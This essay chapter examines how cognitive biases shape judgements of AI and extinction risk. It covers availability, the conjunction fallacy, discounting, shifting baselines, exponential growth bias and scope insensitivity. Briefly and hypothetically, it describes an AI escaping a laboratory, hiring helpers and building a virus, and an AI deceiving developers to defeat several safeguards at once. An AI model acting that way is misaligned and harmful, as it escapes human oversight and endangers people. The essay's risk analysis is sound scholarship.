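When people have no statistics to hand, they use rules of thumb. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, proposed that a few of these lie behind most judgements of probability. One is to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which produces the availability bias. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long warned that it could destroy humanity, applied this research to human extinction in a 2008 chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. He describes a study in which people thought that accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up study found that such errors closely tracked how much two newspapers reported each cause of death.

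Availability can also make people complacent. Many residents of flood plains refuse flood insurance even when the government heavily subsidises it. The geographer Robert Kates concluded in 1962 that they were "very much prisoners of their experience", because they didn't worry about losses greater than those from the worst flood they remembered. Dams and levees can make this worse by stopping the small floods, so people feel safe and build on the plain. Yudkowsky cites work showing that the remaining floods then do so much more damage that average yearly damage rises.

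In an invented example, a town floods every 10 years and loses $1 million each time, or $100,000 a year on average. It then builds a levee that lets through only one flood a century, but the town grows so much behind the levee that this one flood costs $20 million. The average loss has doubled to $200,000 a year, even though the levee looks like a great success because it stops nine floods in ten.

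Something similar could happen with AI. As developers fix the frequent small failures, such as wrong answers and broken code, users see fewer mistakes and may hand over more important work. A rare failure could then do far more damage than the old ones did. This depends on whether the fixes also prevent large failures. A levee doesn't stop a flood that overtops it, but a method that made AI systems reliably follow instructions might prevent both small and large failures.

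The flood evidence has other explanations too. Residents may expect the government to rescue them, which would make refusing insurance reasonable. And for AI, the examples that come most easily to mind are fictional. Yudkowsky complains that journalists bring up the *Terminator* films as if their events had happened before and might happen again. Availability might therefore lead people to expect a war with robots and overlook failures that films haven't shown, so it is unclear whether it makes them worry too much or too little about AI as a whole.

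### Stories with many steps

Films also supply details, and details make a story more convincing than it should be. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment, 88 students read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice at college. They then ranked statements about her by probability, and 89 per cent thought it more likely that Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

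Professional forecasters made the same mistake in the early 1980s. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave a higher estimate for a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations. Detail also affects what people will pay. Business students about to travel to Bangkok offered an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but only $7.44 for insurance on the entire trip, which included that flight.

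Yudkowsky draws the broader lesson from Tversky and Kahneman's work that people overestimate the chance that many things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. Suppose a plan has seven independent steps, each 90 per cent likely to succeed. The chance that all seven succeed is 0.9^7, or about 48 per cent. Now suppose there are seven independent dangers, each with a 10 per cent chance of occurring. The chance of escaping all of them is also about 48 per cent, so the chance that at least one occurs is about 52 per cent.

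These probabilities depend a good deal on whether the events are independent. The chance of at least one of the seven dangers occurring would be only 10 per cent if they always occurred together, but 70 per cent if no two could occur together. The chance that the seven-step plan succeeds completely could be anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent.

Detailed stories of AI doom are open to this criticism. In one such story, an AI system might copy itself out of a laboratory, earn money, hire unwitting helpers and have them build a particular virus. If the story has seven steps, each 70 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story is only about 8 per cent likely. Readers who find it gripping will probably judge it more likely than that. But people might lose control of AI in many other ways, which all add to the total risk, so refuting one story does not refute the broader worry.

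Detailed reassurances have the same weakness. Someone might say that AI is safe because developers will notice dangerous behaviour in testing, hold the system back, persuade their rivals to do the same and keep thieves from stealing it. If safety needs all four, and each is 90 per cent likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all four happen is only about 66 per cent. Yudkowsky's example is a promise that a United Nations commission would develop nanotechnology first, stop it from spreading until there was a defence against it, and keep this up forever.

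The reassurance that several safeguards provide depends on whether they fail independently. If any one of three safeguards would prevent a disaster, and each fails independently 10 per cent of the time, all three fail together only once in 1,000 cases. But an AI system that could deceive its developers might defeat several safeguards at once, and adding more of the same kind would help much less than this calculation implies.

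### How well the findings have held up

Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that the conjunction fallacy had survived every experiment meant to disprove it was too strong, even for the Linda problem. One objection to the Linda result is that people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman's answer, reproduced in Collins's *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, was to show some people only the "feminist bank teller" statement and others only the "bank teller" statement, so nobody could contrast the two. People still ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable, with an average rank of 3.3 against 4.4.

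Another objection is that people make the mistake because they have no stake in getting the answer right. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that significantly fewer people made it when they had a mild incentive to answer correctly, and that the rate fell dramatically when they could consult each other, especially in groups of three. But money doesn't always prevent the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman offered 125 students $25 if a sequence of their choice came up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Sixty-five per cent chose green-red-green-red-red-red over the same sequence without its first green, though the longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one.

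A later preregistered replication with 1,032 people reproduced the Linda result but found no effect for a similar problem about a man named James. The conjunction fallacy is therefore real but depends on the problem, and discussion seems to reduce it. This is mildly encouraging for judgments about AI, since committees and expert panels usually talk before they decide, although everyone on a panel may have read the same gripping story.

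The AI researcher Andrew Critch drew up a list of biases in 2018 with replication in mind, at a time when many well-known results in psychology had failed to replicate. *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, an excerpt from that draft, names five that he considered both reliable and relevant:

- The illusion of control is expecting more success than one's actual chances justify.
- Scope insensitivity is concern that barely grows as the number of victims grows.
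- Escalation of commitment is persisting with a failing course of action.
- The mere-exposure effect is coming to like something through repeated contact with it.
- Optimism bias is thinking oneself less at risk than one's peers.

Critch's list omits availability and the conjunction fallacy, but this is no evidence against them, because he was choosing examples and did not test everything. His choices rest partly on old reviews. The review of the mere-exposure effect covered 208 experiments, but its reliability depends on the quality of those experiments, which date from 1968 to 1987. None of these experiments studied people building advanced AI, so the application to AI is Critch's inference.

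The list is still useful because it concerns developers, whereas most of the research above concerns the public. A team that has worked with a system every day for a year may like it more as a result, and may be reluctant to abandon a design it has already invested heavily in. Most of these errors would make developers too confident, though Critch acknowledges that scope insensitivity could make them either too confident or not confident enough.

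### Whether an AI disaster is a rare event

Many specialists do not think an AI disaster is unlikely, although this research may seem to assume that it is. Their estimates vary enormously, but many are far above 1 per cent. An event can be unprecedented without being improbable. Nobody had walked on the Moon before July 1969, but a landing was quite likely by the time Apollo 11 lifted off.

This objection does not much weaken the findings about experience. Hertwig and colleagues counted any event with a probability of 20 per cent or less as rare, a cut-off they admit is somewhat arbitrary, so their results cover probabilities that would be very high for a catastrophe. And whatever the probability of an AI catastrophe, people have seen none, so their own experience will tend to reassure them. The predictions of prospect theory depend more on the probability, because the theory implies that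 people will give too much weight to a 1 per cent risk they read about and too little to a 50 per cent one. Specialists disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, so describing AI risk as a "small probability of a huge disaster" takes a side in that dispute.

Anyone who says that the probability is tiny also has to show that the figure is reliable. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which people gave ranges for unknown quantities that they were 98 per cent sure contained the true values. The true value fell outside the range 42.6 per cent of the time. Careful calculations can also be wrong. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the materials.

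Suppose a calculation puts the chance of some disaster at one in a million, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the calculation is flawed. If the disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening in that case, its overall probability is about one in 1,000, a thousand times the original figure. People who are nearly certain of doom also need to allow for mistakes in their reasoning. Yudkowsky admits that he once gave a 90 per cent chance that somebody would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, a forecast that later seemed to him "complete gibberish".

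With so much room for disagreement, each side can easily explain away the other's view. People who are calm about AI can attribute the other side's fear to films and vivid stories, while those who are worried can reply that calm people are like residents of a flood plain who have never seen a big flood. Yudkowsky warned that "awareness of human fallibility is dangerous knowledge" for those who apply it only to people they disagree with. He cites experiments on students' political views in which the better-informed students were more prone to bias, since they had more knowledge to use against unwelcome arguments.

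Yudkowsky's chapter lists many psychological reasons why people might fail to worry about extinction, and a reader who is already worried could misuse the list to dismiss anyone who is not. He advises finding an opponent's factual errors before looking for psychological ones, and asks, "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" For AI, this means arguing first about what the systems can do, how they fail and whether the safeguards work.

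## Judging slow and accelerating change

AI systems change while people are still arguing about what they can do. People can care too little about harm that is years away, stop noticing a change that happens gradually, or underestimate how fast a doubling quantity will grow. Persson and Savulescu call the first of these a "bias towards the near future". The other two are errors of perception, and they could mislead even someone who cares deeply about the future.

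### Discounting the future

Discounting means giving a reward or a loss less weight the later it comes. Psychologists often describe it with a formula that James Mazur fitted to pigeons' choices in the 1980s:

V = A / (1 + kD)

In the formula V = A/(1 + kD), A is the amount, D is the delay in years, k is the discount rate and V is what the delayed amount is worth to the person now. If k is 0.2, then 150 in five years is worth 150/2, or 75, so a person offered the choice between that and 100 now takes the 100. If the same person faces the choice ten years earlier, the 100 is ten years off and worth 100/3, or about 33, while the 150 is fifteen years off and worth 150/4, or 37.5. The person plans to wait for the 150, but takes the 100 when the time comes.

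Discounting at a fixed percentage a year never produces such a reversal. At 10 per cent compound interest, 150 in five years is worth about 93 today, and delaying both sums by another ten years reduces their present values by the same factor.

A company could sincerely promise to hold back any model that fails a safety test ten years from now, and then release it anyway because the revenue is now immediate and the harm is still years away. It might also break the promise because a rival was catching up, which has nothing to do with discounting. In either case, the formula is a reason to seek commitments while the lost revenue is still distant, and to write them into law so that they are hard to undo later.

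The tendency seems to be old, since many animals discount delayed food steeply. In 2005, Jeffrey Stevens and colleagues found that marmosets waited longer than tamarins, another small monkey, for a larger reward. Marmosets feed on tree gum and have to wait for it to flow, while tamarins catch insects. This fits the idea that selection adjusts patience to diet, though two species are a small sample. Two years later, Alexandra Rosati and colleagues found that chimpanzees were more willing than people to wait for extra food. People were more patient about money than about food, so patience can vary with the reward even within one species.

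Peter Sozou showed in 1998 how the formula could arise from sensible caution. An animal waiting for a reward may lose it because a rival eats it or the animal dies first. If this happens at a known, constant rate h, the chance of still getting the reward after D years is e^(−hD), which gives steady discounting and no preference reversals. But the animal may not know h. If it treats low rates as more likely than high ones, following an exponential distribution with mean k, then averaging e^(−hD) over that distribution gives exactly 1/(1 + kD).

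Sozou's derivation explains the shape of the discount curve, but it does not justify the preference reversal. Someone who has seen the promised 150 survive for ten years should lower their average estimate of the risk, h, from 0.2 to 1/15. At that rate, 150 in five years is worth 112.5, which is still more than 100. Their preference reverses only if they keep using the old k.

In 2022, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues reported tests on 13,629 people in 61 countries. In every country, people departed in similar ways from discounting the future at a constant rate, which is consistent with premise (1). But their choices also varied with their country's economic inequality and financial conditions, which suggests that "hard-wired" is too strong. Most such research offers people money, and people usually discount losses less than gains, so discount rates from these experiments shouldn't be applied to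 an AI disaster.

### When the unusual becomes normal

People judge whether something is unusual by comparing it with what they are used to, and this baseline shifts. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and Lehner (2019) measured how fast it shifts for weather. They used more than 2 billion social media posts to track how much people in each county of the continental United States talked about the weather each week. People talked more about the weather when temperatures were unusual, but if the same temperatures kept coming back, they soon stopped remarking on them. The study found that, on average, people based their idea of normal weather on just the past two to eight years.

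The extreme temperatures still made people miserable after they had stopped mentioning them, so people had not simply adapted. Moore and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, after the story (untrue of real frogs) that a frog in slowly heated water will not jump out. But social media posts are an indirect measure, because someone can tire of posting about the heat and still believe that the climate is changing.

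A moving baseline can hide a very large change. Suppose a town warms by 0.03 degrees a year, or 3 degrees in a century, and its residents compare each year with the one five years before. The difference is always 0.15 degrees, which ordinary variation in the weather easily hides. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to climate projections, the difference from "normal" stayed small and hard to tell from zero throughout the twenty-first century.

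Showing a slow change as a yes-or-no outcome may help people recognize it. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, showed 799 people graphs of eighty years of winters in a fictional town. Some people saw the average temperature each winter, and others saw only whether the town's lake had frozen. Although the underlying trends were equally strong, people who saw the lake graphs rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for the temperature graphs. Records from five real lakes gave a similar gap, 7.8 against 6.7, and adding a trend line to the temperature graph did not remove the difference.

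The lake graphs worked partly by misleading people. In a further experiment with 398 participants, 73 per cent of those who saw them wrongly thought there had been a sudden shift, as did 56 per cent of those who saw temperatures. But this is weak evidence of a flaw in evolved psychology, because Liu and colleagues found that an optimal statistical method for detecting shifts makes the same error. The method tends to classify a gradual change in the lake records as a switch from one rate of freezing to another, but a similar change in temperatures as ordinary year-to-year variation.

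### Underestimating growth

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to judge exponential growth as closer to a straight line than it is. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every six months reaches 16 after two years and 1,024 after five. Someone who sees it rise from 1 to 2 in the first six months, and expects it to keep gaining 1 every six months, will predict only 5 after two years and 11 after five.

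Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed in 1975 that people underestimate exponential growth. In one task, a pollution index rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and people had to predict its value five years later. The right answer is about 22,000. In tasks like this, it was not unusual for two-thirds of people to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. Telling them about exponential growth did not help, nor did everyday experience of things that grow.

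In three studies of Americans in late March 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that people thought of the growth in coronavirus cases as roughly linear. Participants who were told to avoid this mistake gave higher estimates and were more willing to support social distancing. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that most people drastically underestimated how many infections such measures would prevent, but did better when they were told how long cases took to double instead of the daily growth rate. When asked how much time the measures would gain, the typical participant answered correctly.

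Rephrasing the question therefore removes much of the error, as Gigerenzer's counts of patients do for medical tests. This is evidence against premise (4), at least where somebody knows the growth rate. But people often have to guess whether growth will continue. Epidemics slow as they run out of people to infect, and somebody who assumes every doubling trend will continue forever will make errors at least as large as those of the people in the experiments.

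Forecasts of AI show both difficulties. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who writes about AI, had expected models to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September.

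Todd follows the subject closely but admits to having misread the curve, an example of exponential growth bias. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is equivalent to a rise from 10 to 20, not from 10 to 12. But Todd also had a respectable reason for guessing low. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends. Most forecasters were also right to expect little effect on employment and national income so far.

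Small disagreements about the rate of growth can matter more than the bias. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks models can complete by how long those tasks take people. In its data for 2019 to 2025, that length doubled about every seven months, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot. Over two years, the length would grow about elevenfold at the slower rate and 64-fold at the faster one. AI abilities also do not all grow together. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

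### Losing influence without an alarm

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future without any single breakthrough or hostile AI. Companies and governments serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, companies and governments have less reason to look after people. People who have lost economic importance then find it harder to change the law, and so harder to regain their influence. This slow loss of influence has none of Gilbert's triggers for alarm.

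Discounting makes each step attractive, because a department that automates its casework saves money this year and any loss of influence comes later. People could then miss the total loss if their baseline keeps moving. Suppose organisations hand over 3 per cent of the remaining human decisions each year. Whenever people compare the present with five years earlier, they will find that they make about 14 per cent fewer decisions, which may seem tolerable each time. After 50 years, they will make only 22 per cent of the decisions they started with.

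The handover could also accelerate. If AI systems made 1 per cent of decisions and their share doubled every year, it would reach 8 per cent after three years and 64 per cent after six. Someone who assumed that the share would keep growing by the same amount as in the first year would expect only 7 per cent after six years.

People may notice lost influence sooner than they notice warmer weather, because those who lose it can complain. Workers who lose their jobs have unions, and politicians who lose power have good reason to speak up. Governments could also apply the idea behind the lake graphs by tracking a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a ministry could still run for a week with its AI systems switched off. People would easily notice a failed test, though they might wrongly conclude that the problem had begun that year.

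*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption matters because a financial crash or a serious accident would interrupt the slow change with the sort of event that alarms people. Kulveit and colleagues do not expect alarm alone to be enough, and they call for international coordination, regulation and a good deal of new research.

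### Whether there is time for slow change

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects events to move much faster than this. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A superhuman AI researcher here means, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

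Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on a METR report on Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4 per cent.

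These forecasters use explicit models of growth, so they did not make the mistake of Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants. They may still have reacted too slowly to new evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly again. Well-calibrated forecasters should not be able to predict which way they will next change their minds, but three revisions in the same direction are only weak evidence of a problem.

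More evidence of acceleration comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's results for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

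This does not show that AI is becoming dangerous seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures of ability show no such break. METR tentatively suggests that the measures differ because some models use additional output better than others.

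The acceleration may also be a one-off. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* similarly argues that Anthropic's speed-up may have come from training models to reason, which gave OpenAI the same boost a year earlier, in 2024. Both explanations are plausible, and either would make it risky to project the recent pace forward.

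*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below one half, but not far below, and warns against plans that work only if such a system arrives early or only if it arrives late. Mowshowitz also expects people to lose the ability to change course over a period of time rather than at a single moment. Technical progress could therefore be fast while people lose control gradually, although "gradually" might mean over months.

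Underestimating growth is the more serious problem if the short forecasts are right, while discounting and moving baselines matter more if AI takes decades to displace people. With k at 0.2, a harm two years away keeps 71 per cent of its weight, but one 20 years away keeps only 20 per cent. Discounting therefore explains little of why someone who truly expects a disaster within two years stays calm. A baseline drawn from the past several years also would not hide a transformation that took two.

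### Making a distant risk feel close

A danger two years away can still feel remote. Psychological distance is the sense that an event is far from oneself in time, space, social connection or likelihood. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tried to reduce this distance with stories about people's own lives. Participants described their circumstances, and an AI system began a story in which a policy risk had affected them. Participants continued the story for six or seven minutes while the system suggested phrases.

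One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding. Participants imagined waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut training grants. The other, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. In each experiment, one comparison group read an expert-written text on the same topic, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

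The personalised stories made the risks feel closer than the expert-written texts did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.36 puts the average storywriter above about 64 per cent of the people who read the text. The differences between the stories and unrelated writing were larger, at 0.80 and 0.90 standard deviations.

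Opinions about policy moved less consistently. Support for science funding rose by only 0.16 standard deviations compared with the expert-written text, and the 0.10 difference from unrelated writing was not statistically significant. For protecting satellites, the figures were 0.54 and 0.67. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. But the second experiment also measured attitudes with different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

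Neither experiment was about an AI catastrophe. AI is constantly in the news, so opinions about it may be as hard to shift as those about science funding. Some participants found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable", and more people would probably react that way to a story about human extinction. Gradual disempowerment seems a better subject for the method. About a third of the favourable comments on the satellite story were from people who had noticed how much they depended on satellites, often for ordinary things such as paying by card, and a story about AI could help readers notice their dependence on it in the same way.

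The researchers measured attitudes immediately after the writing, so nobody knows whether the effects last a week. They also warn that the system could make an invented risk feel as close as a real one. Anyone using it for AI risks would first need good evidence that the scenario could happen.

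## Responding to harm on the scale of humanity

A story about one person's life can make a risk feel close, but a disaster that killed everyone would have about eight billion victims, too many to imagine one at a time. Critch's list of errors includes scope insensitivity, in which concern barely grows with the number of victims. Because of this error, someone could think an AI catastrophe is likely and near, yet care little more about it than about a plane crash.

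### Paying to save birds

The standard example concerns wild ducks and geese that die after landing in ponds of waste oil. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked shoppers in two Atlanta-area malls how much they would pay to have the ponds covered. One group read that this would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and another 200,000. After the researchers removed unusable and extreme answers, each group had a little over 280 people. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively, and the median was $25 in all three groups. The average offer per bird was therefore 4 cents in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the third.

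Exxon paid for this research after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989. The company expected the authorities to use similar surveys to put a price on the damage. Desvousges recalls expecting the survey to pass such a simple test. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch suggested that people who give answers of this kind are buying the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause. Saving two hundred thousand birds may provide no more satisfaction than saving two thousand.

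Economists who use these surveys reply that the bird study was a poor one. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, Carson (1997) points out that the questionnaires also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. Respondents could reasonably conclude that the species would be fine in every case. A few very large offers also distorted the averages. When Carson reanalysed the data without the most extreme tenth, people offered significantly more money when more birds were at stake, though his estimates imply only about a third more money for a hundred times as many birds.

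Carson also lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups valued a smaller and a larger benefit and the second group offered significantly more. These refute the claim that people ignore numbers altogether. But they show only that people offer more for a larger benefit, not that they offer enough more, so they do not rule out concern that barely grows. In one study he reanalysed, people offered about $29 to protect a single wilderness area and $79 to protect all 57, which had roughly ten times as much land. Sund and Svensson (2017), in *Estimating a constant WTP for a QALY*, later surveyed 1,400 people in Sweden about paying for better health and did not find even the expected higher offers for larger improvements.

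The amount people offer to pay is a bad measure of their concern about very large harms. Someone who would give $80 to save 2,000 birds would have to give $8,000 to save 200,000 at the same rate, and most shoppers cannot spare that much. Doubt about whether a plan would work can also lower what people offer. Carson cites a survey in Kentucky in which people valued saving all the state's horse farms less than saving three-quarters of them, probably because they did not believe anybody could save them all. People may well be just as doubtful about a promise to prevent human extinction.

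### Sympathy for one and for many

Caring less about each victim as the numbers rise is harder to defend when the victims are human, because a death is just as bad for the person who dies when many others die too. Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, argues that people do this anyway. Most people will go to great lengths to rescue one person whose need they can see, but become numb to the same person as "one of many". He calls this psychic numbing and uses it to explain why the world has repeatedly failed to stop genocide.

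In mathematical terms, the idea is that concern rises with the number of victims, but ever more slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that concern equals the square root of the number of deaths. A disaster that kills 10,000 people then feels only ten times as bad as one that kills 100. Saving 1,000 people out of 2,000 reduces concern from 44.7 to 31.6, or by about 13. Saving 1,000 out of a million reduces it from 1,000 to 999.5, or by 0.5, so the same number of lives seems to matter only about 1/26 as much.

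Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) reported in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* that people judged a programme that saved a fixed number of lives to be more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk overall. The finding has not held up well. FORRT's entry on the paper, in a database of replications, lists a 2021 project by Ziano and colleagues with mixed results, in which three attempts to repeat the first experiment found the opposite effect.

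The evidence is weaker for the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to a particular person than to anonymous victims. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, reported that teaching people about the effect made them give less to the identified victim and no more to the anonymous ones. This became a well-known warning that reasoning can reduce sympathy for one victim without increasing it for others. But according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, a 2024 replication by Maier and colleagues found no identifiable victim effect. In 2016, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley had pooled 41 earlier results and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping.

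A related claim is that people give more to a single identified child than to a group. Researchers tested this on 1,835 Americans, who imagined having $5 and decided how much to give towards an expensive drug for either one sick child or eight. The average gift was about $3 in every condition, and neither the number of children nor seeing names and photographs made a significant difference. People therefore showed no preference for a single identified child, but they were still insensitive to scope, since they gave no more to eight children than to one. The $5 limit may have hidden some of the difference.

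### Whether small groups explain it

The usual evolutionary explanation is that in a small ancestral band, an injured person was probably a relative or somebody who could return the favour, so helping often paid off. The cue for sympathy was a suffering person close by. Nobody could learn of a million people in danger, let alone help them, so selection could not have made sympathy grow with numbers that large. *Scope insensitivity*, a paper on how governments and charities value lives, also attributes weak responses to large numbers to intuitive, emotional judgements, though that explanation doesn't require any particular evolutionary history.

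This explanation implies that people should favour members of their own group, and the test with the sick children supports that: participants offered less when the children were Russian than when they were American, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The explanation accounts less well for why numbers stop mattering. The shoppers were no more sensitive to the number of birds, although birds were never members of human groups and never returned favours. People also tend to notice proportions more than absolute amounts in unemotional matters, such as the price of a car. This general habit could produce numbing even if sympathy had no special evolutionary history.

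In 2011, Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne tested another possibility: that people suppress their own feelings when many victims threaten to overwhelm them. If that is right, people are capable of sympathy for many victims but choose not to feel it, perhaps because it would be too great a burden. Better ways of helping might then do more good than a change in human nature.

Someone who fully accepts psychic numbing need not accept premise (4), that law and institutions cannot make up for such failings in time. Slovic concludes that because feelings are unreliable, governments should design laws and institutions that enforce a proper response to mass murder. Hospital staff similarly follow the same rules for the fortieth patient of the day as for the first, however they feel by then.

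### Eighty per cent and everybody

Unlike other disasters, extinction ends the human future as well as killing people. To tell whether the deaths or the lost future matters more to people, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought it was between the two wars, since survivors of the first could rebuild and humanity might have a very long future.

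*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports studies of how the public judges human extinction, with about 2,500 participants in Britain and the United States. In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, 78 per cent thought extinction would be bad, and most felt strongly that people should prevent it. In the main experiments, participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. Schubert and colleagues chose 80 per cent rather than 99 to make recovery more plausible. They counted participants as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they saw a greater difference between 80 per cent dying and everybody dying than between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying.

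Most people did not find extinction uniquely bad. The researchers then varied the description for other groups. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. A third added a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it did not go extinct. A fourth described that future as a utopia without war or crime, which humanity would reach even after losing 80 per cent of its members. Among people who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, the table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

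| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

All the changes from the original version were statistically significant except the one for sterility in the American sample. A group of 28 people who consider reducing existential risk the most important cause answered the original version very differently, with 24 of them finding extinction uniquely bad.

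Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate victims, for whom they feel strongly, and neglect the long term. This is not scope insensitivity, because anyone who counts only deaths should find the first difference four times as great. With eight billion people alive, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and the second kills 1.6 billion more. The majority leave out the people who would have lived later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates their number at 10^16, more than a million for each person alive today.

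People who leave the future out of their judgement may have overlooked it or may have done so deliberately. The reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that many people had not thought about the future. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But asking people to "remember to consider" something also gives them a hint about the answer the researchers want, and at least half of participants still gave the other one. The utopia version also guaranteed that humanity would recover, whereas somebody who read the original version might have thought that losing 80 per cent of people would end civilisation anyway.

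These results cast some doubt on the hope that stronger sympathy would make people respond better to existential risk. Participants were more likely to single out extinction when the victims were zebras, for whom they presumably felt less sympathy. More compassion for living strangers, which Persson and Savulescu chiefly want, would be good for many other reasons, but it could draw more attention to the immediate deaths. Encouraging concern for future generations is a different approach, and a few sentences of text to that end had a large effect. Schubert and colleagues leave the evolutionary causes of these responses to future research.

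### A priority, but not the first

People can think human extinction would be terrible and still do nothing about it if they consider it very unlikely or impossible to prevent. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations in five studies between July 2022 and March 2024, reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. They asked about extinction in general, with advanced AI as one of several possible causes, so their figures are not comparable with those from surveys specifically about AI.

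Neither explanation fits most people. In the first study, 92 per cent of 185 Americans thought humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction within 100 years was 5 per cent. A sample of 143 people in China gave a median of 15 per cent for this century, though the difference between the countries was not statistically significant. In a separate survey, 80 specialists in extinction risk gave a median of 6 per cent, close to the American figure.

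The agreement with specialists counts against the version of premise (3) in which people fail because they misjudge the danger. But the agreement may be partly due to how the question was asked. In an older study that asked people when humanity would go extinct, only about 3 per cent chose a time within 100 years. People who have never thought about a risk may answer 5 per cent because it sounds suitably small, and many people find probabilities difficult.

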